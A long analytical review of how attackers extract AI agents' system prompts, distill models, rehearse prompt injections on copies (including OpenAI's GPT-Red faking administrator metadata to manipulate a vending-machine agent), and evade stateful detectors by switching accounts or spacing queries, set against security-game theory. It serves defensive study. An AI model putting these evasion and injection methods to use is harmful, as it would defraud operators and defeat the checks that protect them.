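An agent's system prompt contains its operator's instructions, including rules, exceptions to them and often descriptions of the agent's tools. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) built an agent that tries to talk other models into revealing their system prompts. It chooses among 28 approaches, favouring those that have worked but sometimes trying ones it has used less. With up to 20 attempts per model, it met the researchers' definition of success on all 41 commercial models tested.

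That definition is generous because it counted an extraction as successful if different attempts gave similar answers, whether or not the answers were accurate. Only one model gave the actual text of its instructions, and 68% of the results contained little more than the model's identity and generic guidelines. The researchers reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. Some of these models may have had no instructions from an operator, in which case their answers probably described their training.

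The better evidence comes from tests in which the researchers knew the real prompt. They scored how closely the extracted prompt matched it in meaning, with 1 for a perfect match. The average across four leading models was 0.72 with no defence, 0.68 when the prompt told the model not to reveal it, and 0.59 when the prompt also described the known extraction methods.

Choosing the approach mattered more than repeating the request. On Claude Sonnet 4, an agent that simply asked scored 0.80 with either three or ten attempts, while an agent that learned which approaches worked scored 0.76 with three attempts and 0.89 with ten.

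Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, also counted how many of a prompt's key terms an attack recovered. On chatbots running GPT-4o, an instruction to keep the prompt secret cut the share recovered by their best attack from 49.9% to 14.6%, a much larger effect than Zheng and colleagues found. But similarity in meaning fell only from 81% to 73%, so much of the disagreement may come from what each group measured. Against six agents that operate a graphical interface, some attacks scored above 70% on similarity without recovering a single key term, so a similarity of 0.7 can mean that the attacker has learned what sort of agent it is but none of the details. The best attack on these agents recovered between 4% and 77% of the key terms, depending on the agent.

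Li and colleagues then tested whether a stolen prompt helps with injection by trying to make GPT-4o chatbots print a set phrase. The injection worked 13.3% of the time without an extracted prompt and 76.7% with the best one. However, the injections that included an extracted prompt were also worded differently. Much of the gain probably came from the new wording, because the success rate was 40.7% even with the worst extraction, which had recovered only 0.3% of the key terms. The 36-percentage-point difference between the best and worst extractions is a better guide to what an accurate prompt adds.

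### Sixteen million exchanges

An attacker can also copy a model's behaviour by training another model on its answers, a technique called distillation. Companies routinely do this with their own models. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese AI companies of doing it to Claude without permission. It said the companies had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of nearly 700 per account. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

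These accusations come from one company, Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses and uses the same report to argue for export controls on chips. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) reported them as accusations. Anthropic says it identified the companies from IP addresses and request metadata, and that industry partners corroborated some of its findings.

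If the figures are right, a determined organisation can get around limits on individual accounts. Resellers ran networks of accounts and replaced each one that Anthropic banned. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with ordinary customers' requests. By comparison, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) cite as a success a detector of suspicious query sequences that forced attackers to use up to 65 accounts to copy one model (*Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*).

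According to Anthropic, the three companies wanted to improve their own products, so the case is evidence of how much access an attacker can get, not of rehearsal. It is less clear whether a distilled copy would be good to practise on. *ThinkTrap* (2025) studied prompts that make a model reason almost endlessly, and found that they transferred well between models fine-tuned on the same data but poorly between other models of the same family. A copy trained on the target's answers might similarly share some of its weaknesses.

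Filters are easier to copy than whole models because they have few possible answers. In *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* (2025), stand-in models trained on the responses of three commercial services predicted with 80% to 87% accuracy whether each service's safety filter would block a text. An attacker could use such a model to discard texts that the real filter would probably catch.

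### The vending machine

OpenAI used GPT-Red, a model it had trained to find prompt injections, to test rehearsing an attack on a copy of the target. The target, Vendy, was an AI agent that ran a vending machine business in OpenAI's office. Vendy talked to customers on Slack, tracked stock, set prices and ordered products. Andon Labs, which built Vendy, runs autonomous businesses to expose safety problems before they cause widespread harm, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025).

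GPT-Red had three goals: to cut the price of an expensive item in stock to $0.50, the lowest price allowed; to have Vendy order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50; and to cancel another customer's order. It received a description of the system and access to a simulated Vendy. OpenAI says the simulation closely mirrored the real agent and that GPT-Red could observe its tool calls. After trying many messages on the simulation, GPT-Red attacked the production agent and achieved all three goals. The message included fake metadata that made it appear to come from a trusted administrator.

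OpenAI supplied the simulation, so GPT-Red did not have to extract anything. The test therefore shows what an attacker can do with a good copy, but not how hard it would be for an outsider to build one. Vendy's customers could have learned some of what was in the description by using the machine, but they wouldn't normally have seen its tool calls.

It is also a single case, and OpenAI didn't report a run in which GPT-Red attacked the live agent without rehearsing, so it's unclear how much the simulation contributed. Posing as an administrator is an obvious idea, and people tried it on Fiu without success. The simulation probably helped GPT-Red find a version that would work on Vendy. OpenAI doesn't say how many messages GPT-Red sent to the live agent, which would have shown how much warning an alert operator might have had.

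Slack records which account sent each message. If the software had checked the account before letting Vendy change a price, fabricated metadata inside the message would have made no difference, however many times GPT-Red had rehearsed the attack. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses and said in July that new safeguards were being tested.

### How good a copy has to be

A copy can be quite poor and still be useful. Suppose a share *t* of the attacks that work on the copy also work on the live agent, the operator notices each failure with probability *d*, and the first failure noticed ends the attack. Each live attempt then succeeds with probability *t* and ends in a noticed failure with probability *d*(1 − *t*). Otherwise the attacker tries another rehearsed attack. The chance of succeeding before the operator notices is

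*t* / (*t* + *d*(1 − *t*)).

| Rehearsed attacks that work live | Chance of success if the operator notices 5% of failures | If the operator notices 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17% | 2% |
| 10% | 69% | 18% |
| 50% | 95% | 67% |

So when detection is weak, an attacker has a better than even chance of success even if nine out of ten attacks found on the copy don't work on the real target. This calculation assumes that the attacks succeed or fail independently. If they all rely on a weakness that only the copy has, they will all fail against the target.

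The share of attacks that transfer depends heavily on the model used for the copy. Hofer and colleagues developed gradient attacks on Qwen3-4B that rarely worked on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the attacks worked between 22% and 36% of the time on larger Qwen models, and one set worked 7.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Attacks in natural language can transfer more widely, particularly from a strong model to a weaker one, as in Gray Swan's competition. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025), injections also succeeded against other models in an average of 82.5% of the tasks where they had succeeded against GPT-5. But the target may be more robust than the model the attacker practised on. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks that had broken GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4, they worked more than 10% of the time on every other model except Claude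 Opus 4.5, where the rate was between 1% and 5%.

An attacker also learns less from practising on a weak target. In *Give a Positive Review Only* (2025), the attacker hid text in scientific papers to get better marks from AI reviewers, and practised on a simulated reviewer. When the simulated reviewer ran on DeepSeek, it gave almost perfect marks straight away, so the attacker had little reason to improve the text. That text raised GPT-5's marks by only 0.15 points. Text developed using a simulated reviewer that ran on GPT-5 raised marks by at least 2.19 points on all three models tested.

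Some attacks also work on models they were not developed on. *SEAL* (2026), a study of malicious text hidden in tools, developed attacks on models that anyone can download. Those that relied on structural patterns remained effective against GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5. But when OpenAI trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine models at once, many of the attacks it found were too specialised to one model to work on the others.

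An attacker can often practise on the same model the target uses, because most agents run on commercial models that anyone can pay to use. In *Building an Indirect Prompt Injection Workflow*, Guy (2026) describes building an agent on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 through Amazon's cloud service. He then had OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, write, test and refine injections against it. He was attacking his own system, but someone who knew that a company's agent used one of these models could rehearse in the same way. Their practice agent would have exactly the target's weights, which no extraction study has come close to recovering.

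Keeping the instructions secret then protects one of the few parts that the attacker can't buy. How much this helps depends on the agent. It doesn't help when the instructions come with software that users install, because anyone can unpack the program and read them. Zheng and colleagues checked some of their extractions from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against prompts that others had obtained this way. For a public support bot, secrecy forces the attacker to question the live system, where the operator can see the attempt. But this may take only a few messages, since 33 of the 41 models in *Just Ask* responded to a single direct request, though usually with a vague paraphrase. An assistant that reads its owner's email and never answers strangers is much harder to question. In all these cases, an operator should assume that a capable attacker will have at least a rough version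 of the instructions.

### When a copy goes out of date

If an operator replaces the model, an attacker's copy of the old model no longer matches the one in use. The prompts in *ThinkTrap* had little effect on models that were new to the attacker. Attacks can lose much less of their effect when the new model is closely related to the old one. OpenAI replayed attacks from GPT-Red's training on several GPT-5 models. The attacks worked up to nearly twice as often on earlier models as on later ones, which means that many still worked on the later ones.

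The attacker may also be able to update the copy quickly. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. An attacker who buys access may have even less to do. In October, OpenAI pointed the name "chat-latest" to a newer model. Any agent that requested its model by that name switched automatically, as would an attacker's copy using the same name. The attacker would still need to test the attacks again on the new model.

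If a defender rewords the system prompt but keeps the same rules and tools, an attacker's paraphrase of it stays accurate. Changing what the agent may do or adding a check outside the model has more effect. A model change is usually public, but an attacker may learn about a new check only when a well-rehearsed attack fails on the live agent.

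## Guards and patrols: what repeated security games show

An attacker who has rehearsed on a good copy of an agent knows most of its defences before attacking the live system. Airport police likewise expect attackers to know their routines, because anyone can watch a terminal for weeks. Game theorists have studied how to defend a target from someone who watches first, and their results help show what an operator gains by varying a deployment.

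The basic model is the Stackelberg security game. The defender first commits to a policy, which can be random, such as a probability of guarding each target on any given day. The attacker watches long enough to learn the probabilities, then attacks the target with the best expected return, without knowing where the guards will be that day. The Los Angeles airport police, the US Coast Guard and the Federal Air Marshal Service use algorithms that solve such games, according to *Commitment Without Regrets* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2015).

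### One guard and two doors

Suppose one guard protects a building with two doors. A burglar can steal goods worth 3 through the first door and goods worth 1 through the second. The guard stops any break-in at the door he is watching, and the owner loses whatever the burglar takes.

| Time spent guarding the first door | Average loss at the first door | Average loss at the second door | Loss when the burglar picks the better door |
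|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Tossing a coin each night is worse than always guarding the first door, because it leaves the more valuable goods unprotected half the time. Randomising helps only with the right weights. The best choice here is to guard the first door with 75% probability, which makes both doors equally attractive to the burglar.

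The owner could publish the 75% figure without losing anything, as long as each night's choice stays secret. By contrast, publishing how a fixed filter works helps attackers who design their attacks around it.

The 0.75 is the average loss per break-in attempt, and the game does not model how many attempts the burglar gets. The first door is unguarded one night in four. If the guard only turned burglars away, a burglar who tried that door every night would have a 94% chance of getting in within ten nights.

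### A defender who learns

The defender can't find the right weights without knowing what the attacker wants. *Learning to Play Stackelberg Security Games* (Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia, 2018) explains how a defender can work this out by watching where attacks happen. Suppose there are two targets, and the attacker values either both equally or only the first. If the defender guards the first target two-thirds of the time, an attacker who values both will attack the second, and one who values only the first will still attack the first, so the defender can tell which kind it faces from a single attack.

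Such experiments can be too dangerous. In another example, one attack would also reveal which kind of attacker the defender faces, but a successful attack on one of the targets would be extremely damaging. The defender does better to assume the worse kind from the start and never learn which kind it faces. An operator whose agent can make large, irreversible payments is in a similar position.

Balcan and colleagues studied a harder case, in which a different attacker may arrive each round. The defender knows the list of attacker types but not the order in which an adversary will send them. Each round, the defender chooses a set of guarding probabilities, called a mix, sees what happens, and adjusts. In one standard method, the defender starts by giving every candidate mix the same weight. After each attack, the defender calculates how each mix would have done and reduces the weight of those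 that would have lost more. The defender can do this because it knows what each type wants, and so where that type would have attacked under a different mix.

*Regret*, the measure of success here, is the difference between the defender's total payoff and what the defender would have earned by using the best single mix, chosen with hindsight, in every round. If the defender learns which type attacked, regret grows at most with the square root of the number of rounds. With a hundred times as many rounds, the limit on total regret is ten times higher, so the limit on average regret per round falls to a tenth. If the defender learns only which target the attacker chose, the limit on total regret grows with the two-thirds power of the number of rounds, and the same increase in rounds cuts the limit on the average to about a fifth.

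Regret compares a defender's losses with those of the best fixed deployment, so a defender can have low regret and still lose heavily. Against the burglar above, even the best mix loses 0.75 per attempt, and a defender with no regret would lose just as much. An operator with a low-regret guarantee would eventually do about as well as with the best unchanging defence available, which might still be poor.

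The guarantee also depends on the list of attacker types. Balcan and colleagues proved that without any restriction on the types, a defender's regret can average at least half a point per round, where a successful attack loses the defender one point. In their proof, a guard divides his time between two valuable targets, and a third target is worthless to the defender. Each attacker goes for the worthless target only if the guard's division of time falls within a certain range. The next attacker's range is either the upper or the lower half of the previous one, and the defender has to guess which. Past attackers give no clue, so the defender guesses wrong half the time. After 20 rounds, the range is about a millionth of its original width. Any division within that last range would have sent all 20 attackers to the worthless target, so a defender who had used one from the start would have lost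 nothing.

*Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) extends the guarantee to attackers whose number, type and intensity all change from round to round. Intensity is the number of targets an attacker hits at once, which can grow as, for example, a hacker takes over more computers. Regret still grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, even when the defender sees only the combined result of all the attacks. The paper also proves that no method can improve on this rate in its model. For 10,000 rounds, the square root is 100, while the two-thirds power in Balcan and colleagues' result for limited feedback is about 464, although other factors in the two limits also differ. The defender still has to know what each type of attacker wants and the largest number of targets an attacker can hit at once.

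In one version of Balcan and colleagues' method, the defender keeps each mix for roughly 100 rounds out of 10,000. They see this long period as an advantage because it gives attackers time to study the mix and then respond as the theory predicts. But an attacker facing the same AI agent defence over 100 rounds would also get 100 chances to search for a way through.

### Attackers who mislead the learner

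A defender who learns from attacks gives the attacker a reason to mislead. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) shows this with a variation on the two doors. The burglar still values the doors at 3 and 1, but the owner now loses 1 whichever door the burglar gets through.

If the owner knows this, the best policy is again to guard the first door 75% of the time. The burglar then finds both doors equally attractive, and game theorists usually assume that he breaks the tie in the owner's favour by trying the first. On average, the owner loses 0.25 and the burglar gains 0.75. But if the burglar acts as if he valued the doors equally while the owner is learning, the owner learns to guard each door half the time. The burglar then tries the first door and gains 1.5 on average, while the owner loses 0.5, both double the earlier figures.

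Gan and colleagues proved that the attacker's best lie always leads the defender to the policy that is safest against the worst possible attacker. The defender could have calculated that policy without observing anyone, so it gains nothing from learning.

Gan and colleagues propose that the defender decide in advance how to use what it learns, knowing that the attacker may be lying. In the example, an owner who concludes that an even split is best could guard the second door only 49% of the time. A burglar who claims to value both doors equally would then have to choose the second to keep up the pretence, gaining 0.51 instead of the 0.75 he could have had by being honest. However, an owner who always took one percentage point off the second door would do badly against an honest burglar. With the first door guarded 75% of the time and the second 24%, that burglar would also prefer the second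 door, and the owner would lose 0.76. Gan and colleagues therefore developed ways to calculate better policies, which clearly improved the defender's results in randomly generated games.

They assume that the attacker keeps up the pretence forever, because dropping it would alert the defender. This assumption is less reassuring for an AI agent, because an attacker could send crude injections for months, let the operator train a filter on them, and then use a very different one for a single large theft. The operator would discover the deception only after losing the money. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) studies attackers who accept worse results now to mislead the defender for later gain. The paper treats the defender's task as learning from responses that may be partly wrong.

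### Attackers who have watched for only a few nights

The standard theory assumes the attacker knows exactly how likely the defender is to guard each target. A less informed attacker can do the defender more harm. In Gan and colleagues' example, the owner loses 0.25 if the burglar chooses the first door when both are equally attractive. A burglar who slightly overestimates how often the guard is at the first door will choose the second, and the owner will lose 0.75.

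In *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation*, Muthukumar and Sahai (2019) proved that random policies are usually this fragile when one side's loss is not exactly the other's gain, and they recommend moving the policy a little away from the tie. Suppose the burglar watches for 20 nights and assumes that the guard will keep dividing his time in the same proportions. If the guard is at the first door 75% of the time, the burglar wrongly prefers the second door 41% of the time, and the owner's average loss is 0.46. Cutting the guard's time at the first door to 65% lowers those figures to 12% and 0.39. The longer the burglar watches, the closer the owner can safely get to 75%, and the closer the loss gets to 0.25.

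Muthukumar and Sahai also found that a defender can gain very little by misleading attackers about its policy. This suggests that an operator should not rely heavily on attackers misjudging its defences, though their result covers only games with a fixed set of choices.

### FlipIt and the timing of rotation

FlipIt is closer than patrol games to the problem of rotation, because it is about when to act rather than where to put guards. Rotation means replacing an agent's model, instructions or defences so that attacks found earlier may stop working. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) was a response to attackers who secretly steal cryptographic keys. In the game, two players compete for one resource. Either can take control at any time by spending points on a move, and neither knows who is in control until they move. For an AI agent, a rotation would be the operator's move and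 a successful attack would be the attacker's.

*BG-FlipIn* (2025) describes the simplest version, in which each player moves at regular intervals from a random starting time. Suppose an operator rotates every 14 days and an attacker takes control every 28. If neither knows the other's timing, each takeover lasts an average of seven days before the next rotation, so the attacker is in control 25% of the time. An attacker who knows the schedule can strike just after a rotation and keep control for 14 days out of 28, or 50% of the time. If the attacker strikes every 14 days instead, knowing the schedule raises the share from 50% to nearly 100%.

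Making the schedule irregular helps only if the attacker can't see the changes. *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources* (2015) points out that an attacker can easily tell when a stolen key has expired. Similarly, an attacker may notice that an injection has stopped working.

FlipIt also shows how rotation can discourage attacks. Suppose each takeover costs an attacker as much as five days of control are worth. If the attacker can't predict rotations, a takeover lasts half the interval between them on average, so rotating more often than every ten days makes attacks unprofitable. If the attacker can strike immediately after each rotation, the operator has to rotate more often than every five days. Operators seldom know an attacker's costs, though. *When to Reset Your Keys* (2016) criticises FlipIt for needing such detailed knowledge and proposes learning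 the timing from experience.

Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues (2012) applied the game to password resets, key rotation and the refreshing of virtual machines. A thief who has stolen a password has to start again after a reset, because the new random password has nothing in common with the old one. A new version of a language model, however, may share many of its predecessor's weaknesses.

### How long a rotated agent stays exposed

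In FlipIt, an attacker takes control the moment they move. Tulane University's *A Moving Target Defense Game with Random Searching Time* is more realistic because the attacker has to search for a random length of time after each of the defender's moves. An even simpler model shows what this means for rotation. Suppose an attacker needs time *T* to find a working attack on a new configuration, and the operator rotates every *R*. If *R* is longer than *T*, the agent is safe for the first *T* of each cycle and exposed for the rest, so the exposed share of the time is

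1 − *T*/*R*.

If the rotation interval *R* is shorter than the search time *T*, the attacker never finishes searching and the agent is never exposed. With a three-day search and a rotation every 14 days, the agent is exposed 79% of the time. To halve that, the operator would have to rotate about every five days.

Real searches vary in length. If the attacker is equally likely to succeed at any moment, and *T* is the average search length, the exposed share becomes 1 − (*T*/*R*)(1 − e^(−*R*/*T*)). The table compares the two versions with *T* at three days.

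| Rotation every | Exposure if the search always takes 3 days | Exposure if it takes 3 days on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0% | 15% |
| 3 days | 0% | 37% |
| 5 days | 40% | 51% |
| 14 days | 79% | 79% |
| 30 days | 90% | 90% |

Variation in how long an attack takes hardly matters when rotation is slow, but it matters a great deal when rotation is fast, because an attacker will sometimes succeed early, before the next change. If an operator rotates every three days and an attacker needs three days on average, the operator is still exposed more than a third of the time.

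The search may also take far less than three days. Most of the successful searches by Nasr and colleagues took fewer than 100 queries. At one query a minute, that is less than two hours, and an agent that changed every 14 days would be exposed more than 99% of the time. To cut that to 50% against a 100-minute search, the operator would have to change the agent every 200 minutes.

The most important assumption is that old attacks stop working at every rotation. If at least one of them survives with probability *s*, the exposed share rises to 1 − (1 − *s*)*T*/*R*. With a fixed three-day search, a five-day rotation and a 50% chance of survival, exposure is 70% instead of 40%. An attacker with a large collection of old attacks needs only one to survive, and OpenAI's replays of GPT-Red's attacks suggest that many do. Switching among a few configurations has the same weakness, since an attacker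 who has broken all of them can wait for each one to return or try every attack in turn.

The model also assumes that each search starts from nothing and begins only when the operator rotates. Google DeepMind's attackers did much better when they could use lessons from earlier scenarios, so *T* may shrink with each rotation. If an attacker can practise on a new model before the operator adopts it, *T* could be close to zero. But the model also leaves out detection, which might stop the attacker before the search succeeds.

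Exposure is a useful measure when an attacker benefits from lasting control, as with a stolen key, but it is less useful for a single theft. If the search always takes three days, a five-day rotation leaves a thief two days to steal the money, which is as useful to the thief as a month. Only rotating before the search ends would prevent the theft. Rotation also can't undo the leak of a file.

### Where the games fit agents badly

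A patrol planner can list every door in a terminal, but the operator of an AI agent can list only the harmful actions it might take, not every text that might cause one. Balcan and colleagues' guarantee requires a known list of attacker types, so it does not apply to prompt injections. Their proof that no guarantee exists without such a list is probably the better guide to defending against them.

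A burglar who gets past a guard at one terminal also still has to get into the others. But copies of an AI agent can share the same model and defences, so an attack that works on one copy may work on all of them. If 1,000 companies use the same agent and an attack works 30% of the time, sending it once to each should succeed about 300 times. Chen and colleagues model an attacker who can hit several targets at once, but in their model success against one target does not make the others easier to attack.

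Patrol games are about sharing out scarce guards, so they seem to fit agents best when the guards are human reviewers, who are also scarce. Software filters are different because an operator can usually run one on every message. Suppose a reviewer has time to check only one of two kinds of payment, and a fraudulent payment would cost the company 3 for the first kind and 1 for the second. The calculation is the same as for the two doors, so the reviewer should check the first kind 75% of the time. The operator can list the kinds of payment, and can limit the number of attempts by closing an account after a failed fraud.

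### Games applied to language models

Han and Zhu (2025), in *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense*, model jailbreaking as a conversation in which a chatbot accepts, rejects or redirects each request and the attacker then chooses the next one. They acknowledge that nobody can solve the full game, because the number of possible prompts is unlimited. Their defence, the Purple Agent, therefore searches only near the current conversation. It simulates what an attacker might ask next, stores prompts that have worked or would have worked, and blocks new ones that are similar in meaning.

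The table shows the average number of successful jailbreaks by their stronger attacker against DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model.

| Rounds | Without the defence | With the defence | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 17.0 | 5.0 | 71% |
| 100 | 46.4 | 17.7 | 62% |
| 200 | 79.0 | 39.4 | 50% |

The longer the attacker kept trying, the smaller the share of jailbreaks the defence prevented, even though it had more past attacks to learn from. These results are averages of five runs that varied widely, so the trend is uncertain. In 100-round tests on three other models, the share prevented ranged from 20% to 42%.

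Han and Zhu say their defence brings the conversation to a "local equilibrium", where an attacker can no longer gain by trying similar prompts. But an attacker who still succeeds 39 times in 200 rounds has other prompts to try. In practice the defence is a similarity filter combined with a simulated attacker, and the experiments don't show that the game theory adds anything. They don't report testing how many ordinary requests the defence blocks, or how well it works against an attacker who knows how different a prompt must be to get through.

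Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, ask when finding and repairing weaknesses is enough, a question that matters more for long deployments. They cite Apostol Vassilev's proof that no fixed set of guardrails can stop every possible attack, and consider a defender who keeps updating the guardrails. This defender will eventually block every attack if the number of possible attacks is finite, testing always has some chance of finding each remaining one, repairs work, and later updates don't undo them.

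By their formula, if each of 1,000 attacks has at least a 1% chance of discovery per round, 991 rounds are enough to fix them all with 95% probability. For a million attacks, the number rises only to 1,682. But halving the chance of discovery doubles the number of rounds.

Defenders need far fewer rounds of testing when each repair covers a whole family of attacks. Suppose each round finds one of 1,000 attacks at random. Fixing them one at a time takes about 7,500 rounds on average, because late in the process most tests find attacks that the defender has already fixed. If the attacks fall into ten equal families and each repair fixes a whole family, fixing them all takes about 29 rounds on average.

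If the number of possible attacks keeps growing, for instance because the agent can read longer documents or use new tools, an attacker who keeps searching may always have an unfixed attack to find, even if the defender eventually fixes each one.

Majumdar and Chavan model a race in which attacker and defender look for the same weakness. The attacker gains for as long as a successful attack remains usable. If the defender's discovery rate multiplied by its repair rate is high enough, searching is no longer worthwhile and the attacker gives up. In their basic example, this product starts at 1, the threshold is 4, and the attacker wins half the time. Doubling both rates would reach the threshold.

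These values are illustrative and were not measured on any real system. The example also has only one target. If a single discovery were worth 1,000 times as much because it worked on 1,000 copies, the threshold would rise to 4,000, and the defender would have to make both discovery and repair about 63 times faster than at the start. Even then, fast repair would deter only an attacker who needs continuing access, not one who can take everything at once.

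## Rate limits and account bans: from image classifiers to language models

Rotation interrupts an attacker's search by changing the target. An operator who wants to keep the same agent can instead try to cut the search short by limiting how many queries each account may send or banning accounts that seem to be attacking. Researchers tested these defences, and ways around them, on image classifiers before AI agents were common.

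### Why a search takes so many similar queries

*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) studies attackers who can send images to a classifier but can't see inside it. They want to alter an image very slightly so that the classifier gives it a particular wrong label.

Suppose a classifier gives a photo of a dog a 2.0% probability of being a cat. The attacker adds a faint pattern of random noise, and the probability rises to 2.3%. Subtracting the same pattern lowers it to 1.8%, so adding the pattern helps. The attacker tests other random patterns, averages them with more weight on those that made more difference, and changes the image a little in the direction of that average. The attacker then repeats the process from the new image.

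Each pair of queries gives one number about an image with thousands of pixels, so every step takes many pairs. The queries must also stay close to the current image, because a pattern that helps with one photo may not help with another.

The number of queries depends heavily on what the classifier reveals:

| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities for all labels | 99.2% | 11,550 |
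| Top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

When the attacker sees only the label, most small changes to the image leave that label the same. The attacker therefore starts from an image that already has the desired label and gradually moves it towards the original. To compare two candidate images, they add random noise to each many times and count how often it keeps the desired label.

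One commercial service charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500. At that price, the median attack would have cost about $22 if the service returned all the probabilities and about $6,500 if it returned only labels. Hiding the probabilities can therefore limit attackers even if the service doesn't cap their queries.

### Spotting a search in progress

Stateful detection looks for an attack in a sequence of queries instead of judging each query alone. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) describes a detector that stores each account's recent queries. A neural network turns every image into a list of 256 numbers and gives similar lists to images that look alike. When a new query arrives, the detector finds the 50 most similar stored queries and averages their distances from the new one. If the average is below a threshold,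 the detector flags an attack and the operator bans the account.

Two standard attacks still succeeded every time, as long as the attacker kept opening new accounts. One took an average of 14,720 queries and 288 accounts, and the other 325,200 queries and 6,377 accounts. In both cases an account lasted about 51 queries, just over the 50 the detector needs before it can flag anything.

Chen and colleagues then tried to beat their own detector by disguising the queries, for instance by changing each image's brightness. A disguised image looks different to the detector but usually gets the same label. Their most successful disguise, learned by a neural network, reduced the number of accounts to 97, but the attack then worked only 76% of the time.

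Chen and colleagues set the threshold to flag 0.1% of ordinary images. At that rate, if false alarms are independent, a customer who sends 1,000 ordinary images has a 63% chance of triggering at least one and losing the account. They acknowledge that a real service may need a lower rate.

In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) rejected suspicious queries instead of banning accounts, so a customer loses only one answer to a false alarm. They also assumed that attackers have many accounts, so their detector compares each query with recent queries from all accounts. It rounds off the pixel values, converts overlapping strips of the image into short codes using a secret value, and keeps 50 of the codes as a fingerprint. If two fingerprints share more than half of their codes, the detector treats the later query as part of an attack.

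Blacklight usually detected an attack within two to seven queries, although detecting one slow attack took up to 48 on average. No attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. When the same researchers tested the detector by Chen and colleagues against attackers who switched accounts, 78% to 100% of attacks succeeded. That detector clears its history after each alarm, so it flagged fewer than 2% of the attack queries.

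Blacklight also has to clear its records periodically to save storage. An attacker could stop at each rejection and resume after the records are cleared. With a daily reset, the fastest attack would take about three years, which is a problem only if the classifier stays the same for that long.

### Attackers who learn from rejections

An attacker can also learn about the detector from its rejections. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Hooda and colleagues (2023) first used rejections to estimate how different two queries had to be to avoid detection. They then adjusted existing attacks to keep their queries about that far apart.

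This adjustment raised the success rate of six attacks against Blacklight from zero to between 81% and 99% on small images and between 38% and 100% on larger ones. The most successful attack on small images took about 1,540 queries, compared with roughly 900 against an undefended classifier. At $1 to $1.50 per 1,000 queries, Blacklight raised the cost of an attack by anywhere from less than $1 to about $18.

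Ordinary attacks, which had become much more efficient by then, defeated the account-banning detector. They needed between 67 and 1,063 queries and between 2 and 21 accounts, though the lowest figures are for attacks in which any wrong label counted as success. In most of these attacks an account still lasted about 50 queries, but that was now a much larger share of what an attacker needed. A limit that an operator sets when launching an agent can likewise become too loose as attacks become more efficient.

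Making the detector stricter didn't stop the attacks. When Feng and colleagues raised Blacklight's similarity threshold, the false alarm rate rose from 0.2% to 0.9%, yet every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. The attacks adapted by spacing their queries further apart.

Hooda and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of detectors, the fewer false alarms an operator accepts, the lower the highest possible detection rate. This maximum falls further as the attacker spreads the queries out. But spreading queries farther from the current image gives the attacker a poorer estimate of what to change.

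Later detectors look for other signs of a search. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) links each query to the most similar earlier ones. An attack forms a branching tree, because the attacker tests many variations of an image, moves to a better one, and tests variations of that. Ordinary queries form no such pattern. Feng and colleagues' attacks succeeded 4.08% of the time against this detector, compared with 77.63% against Blacklight. The detector raised false alarms on 0.04% of ordinary queries.

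*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, June 2026) added a check on the classifier's answers. During an attack, the probability of the original label drifts as the attacker makes progress. Stills from a security camera look alike, but their probabilities show no such trend. On the larger images, this detector had a false-alarm rate of 6%, compared with 42% for Blacklight.

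Blacklight's 42% false-alarm rate is about 200 times the rate Feng and colleagues measured, mainly because more than a quarter of the ordinary images in the new test were camera stills. An operator therefore can't rely on a published false-alarm rate without knowing how similar its customers' queries are to one another.

Lee and colleagues also report that the attacks by Feng and colleagues never succeeded against their similarity check within 50,000 queries. This result is less convincing than it looks because Lee and colleagues' versions of two of these attacks also failed every time against Blacklight on small images, where Feng and colleagues had succeeded 82% and 98% of the time. Lee and colleagues also didn't test an attacker who tries to hide the drift.

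### Counting suspicious messages

Similarity checks can work on text when the attack makes many small edits. Feng and colleagues tried an attack that swaps words for synonyms to make a classifier misjudge film reviews. Blacklight, a similarity check, cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 0%, but a version that spaced its queries further apart succeeded 78% of the time.

Someone attacking a chatbot can pose as an auditor in one message and ask for a poem in the next, so the messages may have little in common except their purpose. A defence can instead judge each message separately and count how many from each user look like attacks.

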